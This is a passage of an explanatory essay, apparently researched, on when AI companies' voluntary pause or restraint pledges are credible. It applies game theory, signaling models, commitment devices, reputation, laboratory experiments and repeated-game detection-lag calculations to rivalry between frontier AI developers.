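# When voluntary pause or restraint pledges by AI companies are credible

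## What is a restraint pledge, and what does it take for one to be believed?

A restraint pledge is a public promise by an AI company to delay, limit or stop some AI work that it could otherwise do. The pledges that draw the most attention come from companies that build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best known of these companies are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Many people inside them fear that more capable models will help attackers break into computer systems, help someone build a weapon, or escape human control. But the companies also compete for customers, researchers and capital, and one that slows down gives the others time. Keeping a pledge therefore puts a company at a disadvantage, usually long after the announcement, and governments, rivals and the public have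 to decide before then whether to rely on it. A pledge is credible when a well-informed outsider has good reason to expect the company to keep it despite that disadvantage.

Many of the safety announcements companies make don't meet this definition. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes them as concerning product testing, security and public trust. A company could honour all eight without slowing the training of its next model. A call for restraint isn't a pledge either. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI, but didn't promise to slow their own work. Pausing isn't in itself a pledge either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum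 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. That may be informative about OpenAI, but it didn't commit the company to any later restraint.

### Kinds of pledge

A company can pledge to hold back a model's training (the long computation that produces it), its public release, or its use inside the company. A pledge that covers only release still lets the company use a new model in its own research. If that model helps build a better one, which in turn helps build a better one still (recursive self-improvement), the pledge does not restrict the most worrying part of AI development.

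Pledges also differ in whom they bind, and a pledge signed by many companies may bind each one only with respect to its own models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). This covers training as well as release, but an alarming test result at one company does not oblige the other nineteen to act. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a stronger arrangement in which frontier developers pause together once one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

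Pledges also differ in form. An unconditional pledge holds whatever anyone else does, while a conditional one holds only if named others hold back too, so a single refusal can end it. In a third form, used in the Seoul undertaking, the result of an assessment triggers the pledge, so it matters a great deal who runs the assessment and who sets the threshold.

### Why companies race towards an outcome they fear

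Companies that all fear the same disaster may still need pledges to slow down, because each may believe it cannot safely do so alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives across the industry who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has a standard explanation of how companies can keep racing despite a shared fear.

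Suppose companies A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which applies them to rival states. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

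If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B's position is the same, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead companies to race even if neither is reckless or misinformed. A bare promise does not help, because each company can see that the other will want to break its promise, even if the other believes the promise it has received.

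The table changes if the race is more dangerous, or the prize smaller, than the players supposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for both. They first cut the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, on the ground that racing raises the risk of catastrophe. That alone leaves the dilemma intact. They then cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Now racing is no longer strictly better in every case (though it is still never worse, which makes for a fragile sort of peace). Take one more point off the prize, so that each company actually prefers joint restraint to winning, and the game becomes a different one:

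| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he expects someone else to. So there are two stable outcomes, everyone restrained or everyone racing, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other.

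*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general condition for how confident A must be that B will hold back. If A assigns probability *p* to B holding back, A should hold back when its expected payoff from doing so is greater than its expected payoff from racing. In the stag hunt above, that means 3*p* > 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is greater than one half. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, *p* would have to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. So, at least in a game played only once, enough trust can make holding back the better choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

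*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum essay, holds that whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether the probability of disaster exceeds a threshold. If joint restraint is worth zero, winning gains *W*, disaster loses *D*, and the winner's AI brings disaster with probability *q*, then racing against a restrained rival is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, and so worse than joint restraint, once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

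The calculation can be very different for a company, because a firm cannot lose more than everything it has. Askell and colleagues note that firms may for this reason give too little weight to catastrophic risks. If winning would multiply a company's value by ten, its owners stand to gain nine times what they could lose, and by the same formula racing pays until the chance of disaster reaches 90 per cent. With *q* at 10 per cent, executives who count their own lives and everyone else's may be in a stag hunt, while shareholders who count only their shares are in a prisoner's dilemma. Published models of rivalry between states don't show which of these two calculations determines a company's decisions.

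Even so, restraint between purely self-interested firms is more plausible than a single-round game suggests. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing regardless of safety and pacing (keeping capabilities level with safety knowledge) are both stable outcomes. When it is high, pacing is stable but racing regardless is not.

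One of their worked cases falls in that band. Two firms that start level at the edge of safety and pace together permanently would each be worth 0.4 on the model's scale, against about 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival never does gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

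A pledge can make the most difference when the risk is intermediate. When the risk is low, a profit-seeking company would break its promise, and when the risk is high enough, it has reason to slow down without one. In between, each company's best choice depends on what it expects from the other, so a pledge that the other side believes can lead both to hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a compatible result for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*: once the perceived risks outweigh the gain from being first, the countries may still race, but cooperation between them becomes more stable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), also writing about states, find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the incentive to race is strongest when neither rival is clearly ahead.

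### Three questions about any pledge

A pledge alone does not show whether a company means it, even when both companies would like to hold back. In the stag hunt table, B's restraint raises A's payoff from 0 to 3 if A holds back too, and from 1 to 2 if A races. A therefore wants B to hold back whatever A itself intends to do, so a company planning to race has reason to make the same promise as a company planning to stop.

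A sincere pledge can still fail if the company no longer wants to keep it once restraint starts to hurt. Jervis observed that governments cannot bind their successors: "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power." Companies also replace their chief executives and take on new investors. A rival's unexpected release can make a pause that looked like a minor sacrifice in January look ruinous in June. In terms of the tables, the payoffs would then have changed since the company made its promise.

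A restraint pledge is easier to believe when rivals would notice a breach quickly, because they could then respond at once, which removes much of the reason for cheating. But companies use models internally that outsiders have not seen, so a breach could go unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer it takes rivals to see a firm's progress, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before anyone reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

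The second and third questions call for different remedies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) distinguish a commitment device, which changes the payoffs so that a party prefers to keep its word, from verification, which makes a breach visible without changing the payoffs. They count a public statement as a weak commitment device, since whoever goes back on it loses some reputation. But that loss happens only if someone finds out about the breach. A company could also open its records to inspectors and still have a strong incentive to break its pledge openly.

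### Vague pledges, precise pledges and small ones

In an invented example, two companies make pledges. Company A announces, "We will slow the development of our most powerful models if the risks become unacceptable." Company B announces, "Until 1 July 2027 we will not begin or continue any training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, whether for release or for internal use. An outside auditor will have access to our computing records and publish a finding each month."

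Suppose that in March 2027 each company trains a model with three times that much computation. B has broken its pledge, and the auditor can say so in its next report. A can claim that it judged the risks acceptable, or that it did slow down compared with how fast it might have gone. Nobody can prove otherwise, because A never named a speed, a measure of risk or a judge. Askell and colleagues note more generally that where an agreement is unclear, there may be no sharp line between keeping it and breaking it, and so nothing definite for the other side to respond to.

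Real pledges can leave the company to judge whether their conditions have been met. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI did. The sentence gives no test for which rivals are value-aligned, so OpenAI could always decide that none of them was.

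A precise pledge can also fail. Without the auditor, outsiders could not check whether B had stayed under its limit, because they cannot count the operations inside a private data centre. B could also train several models just under the limit, or find methods that get more capability from the same computation, without breaking its pledge.

Or B may never have planned a run that large before July. Its pledge would then be precise, checkable and thoroughly credible, but it would change nothing. Evidence that a company will keep a pledge is therefore not evidence that the pledge is adequate, meaning that keeping it would reduce the danger by enough to matter.

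Fudenberg and Koh's model can illustrate how long a pause might need to last. Suppose the leading models are ahead of safety by six months of progress at racing speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Both firms would then have to stop for a full year before safety caught up. A three-month pause, perfectly kept, would close a quarter of the gap. Disaster would remain possible throughout the pause, because existing models would still be ahead of what anyone knows how to make safe. If only the firm that is behind pauses, the frontier doesn't slow.

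Making a pledge strong enough to be adequate also makes it less credible. A short pause, or a limit set above a company's existing plans, is easy to believe because the company gives up little by keeping it. A pledge large enough to close the gap in that example would require a company to give up a year of progress, so the company would be more tempted to break it.

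## What can one company's promise to hold back tell outsiders?

A company that promises to pause for a year may mean it, or it may want its rivals to slow down while it carries on. Because the promise sounds the same either way, outsiders have to judge how likely each kind of company would be to make it, and whether a sincere company will still want to keep it when the time comes. Economists and scholars of international relations had studied both problems for decades before anyone applied that work to AI.

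### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make freely and go back on without penalty. It can still be informative. If two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and one waves the other through, the other has good reason to trust the wave, since neither wants a crash. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk between two sides whose interests partly diverge. In the model, a better-informed sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. The ranges get coarser as the two sides' interests move apart.

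For example, a company's private tests might score a new model's danger anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants to set restrictions at that same number, and the company wants them 10 points lower. The example assumes that each side's displeasure grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, the company would always report a number 10 points too low. The most the company can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. A company whose model scores exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, midway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't care which message it sends. A company with a score below 70 prefers to send the lower message, and one with a score above 70 prefers the higher. If the company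 wants restrictions 25 or more points lower than the regulator does, the regulator can't learn anything from its messages.

A restraint pledge is an even harder case, because a company planning to race wants the same reaction from listeners as a sincere company does, and both will say whatever gets that reaction.

Evidence would help outsiders judge a pledge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. If a company could show training records that it couldn't fake, its refusal to show them would look suspicious. But a pledge concerns the future, so on the day a company announces one, it has no records yet to show that it kept it.

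### What a costly signal has to cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could tell good applicants from poor ones when both would describe themselves as good. Suppose less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. With 1.5 units, a less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying, while a more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. So only the more productive workers study, and the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity.

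Any threshold between 1 and 2 would sort the workers equally well. A higher threshold in that range puts a greater burden on the productive workers but gives the employer no extra information, so a bigger sacrifice isn't necessarily more informative. The signal works because the burden differs between the two groups.

The same reasoning gives a condition for pledges. Let *b* be what a company gains if outsiders believe it. A costly signal, such as giving up a profitable launch, costs a sincere company *c*<sub>S</sub>. It costs an opportunist, meaning a company that will break the pledge when that pays, *c*<sub>O</sub>. The signal separates the two when

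*c*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *b* < *c*<sub>O</sub>.

If *b* is 100 and the signal costs the sincere company 60 and the opportunist 150, the sincere company gains 40 by sending it and the opportunist would lose 50, so only the sincere company sends it. If the signal costs each of them 60, both gain 40 and both send it. Outsiders then learn nothing about a company's intentions from the signal, even though the company gave up something valuable to send it.

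Separation is rarely that clean, so it helps to work with probabilities. Imagine an outsider who thinks at first that a company has a 0.3 chance of being sincere. Sincere companies make a certain pledge with probability 0.9 and opportunists with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a company which has pledged is sincere is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

The pledge has barely changed the outsider's estimate of whether the company is sincere. If sincere companies make a more demanding pledge with probability 0.6 and opportunists with probability 0.1, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 that a company making it is sincere. Fewer sincere companies make this second pledge, but it is much stronger evidence of sincerity.

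When nearly every company pledges, a refusal is more informative than a pledge. In the easy case above, the outsider's belief in a company that stays silent falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. The Seoul undertaking, which twenty companies signed, is probably closer to the easy case than to the demanding one.

A signal can also sort companies by the wrong trait. Spence points out that a characteristic may be a good signal for some jobs and not for others, because the difficulty of acquiring it depends on one ability and not another. A company loses little by pausing training if it has no large run ready or is waiting for chips. Outsiders who see such a pause learn that it was easy for the company, but not much about what the company will do once its chips arrive.

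Holding back may sometimes benefit a company commercially. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and withheld it from the public, citing among other things its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Only a closed network of partners got access, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called the company's warnings a hype machine designed to help it corner the market. Even if the danger is real, the criticism could have some force, because an opportunist might also withhold a model if doing so brought publicity and eager corporate customers. The decision may have been right, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the lost sales alone would suggest.

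### Paying now or paying for a breach

Political scientists distinguish signals by when the sender bears the cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two methods state leaders can use. They can sink costs, which means spending something now that they can't recover later, as when a government mobilises troops. They can also tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. The usual example is audience costs, the punishment that voters at home inflict on a leader who backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

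The example above shows why tying hands is attractive. Both companies will pay an upfront cost of 60. If a penalty of 150 for breaking the pledge replaces that cost, the sincere company expects to pay nothing, while the opportunist expects to lose more than the 100 it would gain. But this depends on outsiders catching the breach. With an even chance of detection, the expected penalty drops to 75, and the opportunist pledges too.

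Patell and Guest (2026) identify a worse problem with sunk costs in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its adversaries, because it could then wait in safety until it was strong enough to dominate them. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept.

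Some of this applies to companies. Suppose a believable pledge makes rivals slow down, and this is worth 100 to a sincere company, which wants a safer pace, and 300 to an opportunist, which wants to take the lead while the others wait. Only the opportunist would then make a public sacrifice of 150 to be believed, so the sacrifice would be evidence of opportunism. If the lead is worth less, the opportunist may gain less from its rivals' restraint than the sincere company does, and a public sacrifice can again be evidence of sincerity. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the companies believe the lead is worth.

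*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It uses Fearon's two mechanisms, tying hands and sinking costs, and two that Quek (2020) added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The sender incurs reducible costs up front but can recover them by keeping its word.

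CSET's examples of costly signals include a public commitment to test AI models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing to account for the use of chips in data centres (installment costs), and investing in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down, but a testing facility costs the same whether or not the company keeps its promise, and an opportunist may want one anyway to build better products. Accounting for chips may cost little and still be useful, because it could show outsiders whether a company has started a forbidden training run.

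Real signals usually combine an immediate expense with a change in the sender's later incentives. Mobilising an army is expensive whatever happens next, and it also makes a government readier to fight. Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that bluffing is possible, contrary to Fearon's result. A company that announces a pause likewise gives up revenue now and stakes some of its reputation on what it does later. To outsiders, even an expensive pledge should therefore make sincerity more likely but not certain.

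### When a sincere company changes its mind

A signal can reveal at most what a company intends today. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can fail even if nobody lies and nobody's values change. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build, and the government puts up the dams. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the best plan at the outset stops being the best choice once other people have acted.

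A pause can have the same structure. Suppose a company's rivals will slow down this year if they expect it to pause next year. The company gains 100 if they slow down and loses 40 by pausing, so the whole plan is worth 60 and the company sincerely intends to carry it out. By next year, the rivals have either slowed down or not, and the company can't change that. Pausing would now only lose it 40, so it keeps training. Rivals who foresee this never slow down, and the company gains nothing. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even to a decision-maker who weighs the entire future correctly, because by the time it chooses, others have already acted on what they expected it to do.

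Intentions can also change, and not only when new leaders take over. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and add that a state close to overwhelming power may come to want things it did not want before. Suppose a sincere company has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its commitment, because of a new chief executive or poor quarterly results. The company that an outsider rated 0.72 likely to be sincere at signing would then be about 0.46 likely to be sincere after two years, slightly less than even odds.

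Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can gain by giving up their freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" convinces nobody, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes his claim true, because going higher would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. An AI company could create a full commitment device in a similar way, by signing a contract to forfeit a large sum if it starts a certain training run before a certain date.

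Schelling also saw that such contracts are weak because the third party can release the buyer from the bet, and the seller can pay him to do so. The problem may be worse with an AI pledge, because the company itself will want the release. If the third party is an investor who would profit from the forbidden training run, the investor may waive the penalty without payment. The company could instead sign with many parties, which makes it harder to buy them all off, or with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

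Another remedy is for a company to hand over something valuable that it loses if it breaks the deal. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, analysed how firms use such "hostages" to support exchange. He described credible commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, mainly where the parties have made specialised investments they can't reverse. Two AI companies could each place a deposit with an outsider, who would pass a defector's deposit to the company that had kept its word. This would reduce both the gain from cheating and the loss to the company that was cheated.

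Patell and Guest examine a scheme for states, in which a country puts assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. They prefer computing hardware to money. A country that gets its money back after five years can wait until then to defect. Chips in a foreign data centre can stay there indefinitely while their owner uses them remotely, and the host can seize or destroy them after a breach. The deposit has to exceed the gain from a breach divided by the chance of detection, so if a breach is worth 500 and outsiders would catch half of all breaches, the deposit must be more than 1,000. The amount is hard to set because a sum that seems enormous before a technological breakthrough may be trivial to the country that achieves it.

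Theory offers several ways to bind oneself, but actors may not want to use them. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) disputes that states commonly tie their hands. He argues that they avoid it wherever they can because they fear the commitment will drag them into the wrong war. Leaders who want to be more convincing tend to sink costs instead, which leaves them free to change course. Reiter finds that every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language that gives its members room to stay out of a war. Allowing for that language, he finds no clear violations of alliance treaties over the same period.

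That record is a reason to be wary of judging pledges by how often companies keep them, since a promise with enough escape clauses is almost impossible to break. Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, where the consequences of inflexibility are extreme, and expects people to accept stricter commitments where flexibility matters less. But a company that believes it is racing for its survival may see its position much as those governments saw theirs, and its lawyers would probably write similar clauses.

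### When reputation is enough, and when it isn't

Companies keep many of the promises they make without posting a deposit, because they will need people's trust again. In Spence's account, job applicants enter the market so seldom that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signalling, and the cost of the signal takes the place of that reputation. The leading AI companies do have a reason to build one, because they are few and famous and deal with the same governments, customers and researchers year after year.

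Suppose a company's reputation is worth 30 a year, starting next year, and the company discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Losing that reputation for good would cost it 30 / 0.1 = 300. The threat of that loss would keep the company to its pledge if it could gain 100 by breaking it, but not if it could gain 1,000.

Schelling also noted that a party can stake its reputation on a promise only if the other side can see both the promise and the outcome. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has kept a pledge not to release a model, since a public release is hard to miss. But if the company pledges not to use a model for internal research, they can't tell unless someone from outside can inspect its work.

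People must also disapprove of the breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Similarly, customers might not punish a company for breaking a pause if they got a better product, and investors might welcome the breach. Employees who joined because of the company's stance on safety are more likely to disapprove, if they find out.

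A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because opportunists also have reasons to build one. Suppose a company gains 20 for each year that others trust it and could gain 50 at any time by breaking its word. With five years of competition left, it would lose 100 in future gains by breaking its word, so it keeps it. With two years left, it would lose only 40, so it breaks it. Until then, it behaves just like a company that would never break its word.

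A promise to hold back is much less credible if a single breach could win everything. Recursive self-improvement might turn a short lead into a permanent one, so the gain from one secret training run could exceed anything the company could lose in ordinary business. Even a 10 per cent chance of a prize worth 5,000 is worth 500, more than the company's good name in the example above. The company may also have less to lose from a breach. States punish each other's broken promises through their later dealings, and Patell and Guest observe that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. A company that had won the race might likewise have little need for its rivals' trust. Patell and Guest don't think the penalty would disappear, since a dominant power may still prefer admiration to fear, but they doubt that what remained would be enough by itself to deter a breach.

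Reputation will restrain a company less if its leaders believe that breaking the pledge would win such a prize, whether or not it would. Outsiders who know the leaders believe this should discount the pledge accordingly.

### What people do in experiments

In these models an actor keeps a promise only when doing so is in its interest, but people in laboratory experiments sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired strangers. The first player could end the game with $5 each or trust the partner. A trusted partner could keep $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. Without messages, 44 per cent of partners chose to roll. When partners could first send a written message, which was often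 a promise, 67 per cent did. These messages were what economists call cheap talk, because they were not binding and didn't change the payoffs. They still changed behaviour, even though a first player who got nothing couldn't tell betrayal from bad luck.

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt about disappointing someone's expectations. Christoph Vanberg tested that explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). He let subjects exchange messages and then secretly gave some of them new partners, who might have received a promise from somebody else. The partners' expectations were much the same in both cases, but subjects kept their own promises more often than they fulfilled someone else's, which suggests that they cared about keeping their own word.

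Audiences also care about broken commitments, at least when presidents make them. In survey experiments reported in Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to repel an invasion and then stayed out than of one who stayed out from the start.

Quek ran experiments to measure how much a signal's cost affects whether people believe it. In December 2017, he told 1,707 American adults that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four kinds of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

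| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a small cost raised belief no more than no cost did. One explanation, which Quek takes from Fearon, is that people read a small signal as a sign that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a larger one. Compared with no cost, a high cost clearly raised belief for sunk costs and raised it more modestly for tied hands, but the increase for installment costs could easily be chance. Belief rose at every step only for reducible costs, which is mildly encouraging for deposits that a company gets back by keeping its pledge.

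Comparisons along each row are safer than comparisons between rows. All four signals in the first column cost nothing, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone apparently shifted ratings by more than a point, which is more than most of the costs did.

Quek also describes an earlier set of games that he ran with real money at stake. Senders he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative. But receivers were no more likely to give way when they saw it. An honest company could therefore make an expensive gesture that ought to persuade its rivals, yet not change what they do.

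These results apply only partly to companies. Quek cites a study in which political elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did, so executives may *read* signals much as ordinary people do. But his subjects judged threats of war, and a promise to refrain from something may work differently. CSET also warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

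The evidence on *keeping* promises is harder to apply to companies. Participants in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment who kept their word gave up $4, decided alone, and had written the promise themselves. A chief executive who announces a pause answers to a board and to investors, and may have left by the time the pause begins to hurt the company. A successor would then inherit someone else's promise, and Vanberg's subjects felt less bound by promises that other people had made.

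## When can competing companies hold one another to a pledge?

If rival companies have made the same promise, a chief executive has a reason to keep it even if they don't feel bound by a predecessor's word, because the rivals may start racing again as soon as they discover a breach. This threat can work even if the companies are dishonest and no court enforces the pledge. It does require the companies to keep competing long enough for one that cheats now to have something to lose later.

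### Restraint backed by the threat of a race

Suppose two companies face the prisoner's dilemma every month. Each earns *R* in a month when both hold back and *P* in a month when both race. A company that races while the other holds back earns *T*, the temptation to cheat, and *T* > *R* > *P*. The companies value later payoffs less. One unit next month is worth *d* today, one unit the month after is worth *d*², and so on, where the discount factor *d* lies between 0 and 1.

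Each company promises to hold back until it catches the other racing, and to race for ever after that. Let the detection lag, which is the time between a breach and its discovery, be *L* months. A cheat then earns *T* for *L* months and *P* from then on, which is worth

[(1 − *d*<sup>*L*</sup>)*T* + *d*<sup>*L*</sup>*P*] / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the promise for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when *R* ≥ (1 − *d*<sup>*L*</sup>)*T* + *d*<sup>*L*</sup>*P*, which rearranges to

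*d*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The companies need a monthly discount factor of at least 0.50 if the lag is one month, 0.79 if it is three months and 0.89 if it is six. In each case, a payoff on the day of discovery has to be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

That would be easy to satisfy if the race went on for ever, since a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year could then be trusted with a lag of about seven years. But the race might end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a government taking over the industry or a third company winning. If the race continues from one month to the next with probability *q*, and neither company earns anything once it stops, a payoff next month is worth only *qd* as much as the same payoff today. If *d* = 0.99 and the race has a 10 per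 cent chance of ending each month, it is 72 per cent likely to end within a year. The effective discount factor is then 0.891, barely enough for a six-month lag. With a 20 per cent chance each month, the factor is 0.792, which is slightly too low for even a three-month lag.

Executives who expect the race to end soon have less reason to keep a pledge, however patient they are. A known end date weakens the pledge further. Nobody can punish a breach in the final month, so both companies race then. Since they will race in the final month anyway, neither has a reason to hold back the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

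Companies must also be willing to carry out the threat. If a race would probably destroy both of them, a company might prefer not to respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both stable at an intermediate level of risk. At that level, a firm does better by racing if its rival races, so the threat is believable and can sustain pacing. When the risk is high enough, the threat is no longer believable, but the model then has an equilibrium in which each firm paces whatever the other has done.

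Their model also gives the longest lag the firms can tolerate. Suppose profits make permanent pacing worth 0.4 and permanent racing 0.345, as in their case described earlier, but the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The longest tolerable lag is then about the time a racing firm would need to multiply its profits by 3.4 if its rival stood still. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with employee-like access, could shorten the lag. However, racing together remains a stable outcome at every lag, so quick detection can make restraint possible but does not ensure it.

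Faster detection can even do harm, up to a point. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can never restart once they stop. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. At a middling level of trust, they may both stop immediately or both race forever. Faster detection can then rule out the outcome in which both stop, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection makes that outcome possible again.

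### When cheating itself can win

The arithmetic above assumes that a company that cheats must still compete in the race that follows. Set *d* at 0.95 and the lag at three months, with the same payoffs as before. Keeping the promise is worth 60 and cheating only 31.4, so restraint looks safe. Now suppose that a company that cheats has some chance of winning the whole race before anyone notices, and that winning is worth 500. Cheating becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 7 per cent.

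A harsher punishment hardly helps, because rivals can't punish a company that has already won. Even if the race after discovery were worth nothing, an 11 per cent chance of winning the prize of 500 would still make cheating worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race where the winner takes nearly everything, similarly concludes that verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" unstable.

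This may get worse over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause in which two countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The more chips a country has when it cheats, the faster it can catch up and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years in. The agreement becomes unsustainable in month 19, when the countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to about month 32.

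These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, but the mechanism applies to companies too. A pledge that stops training but lets companies keep buying chips becomes easier to break the longer it lasts.

### More companies, and unequal ones

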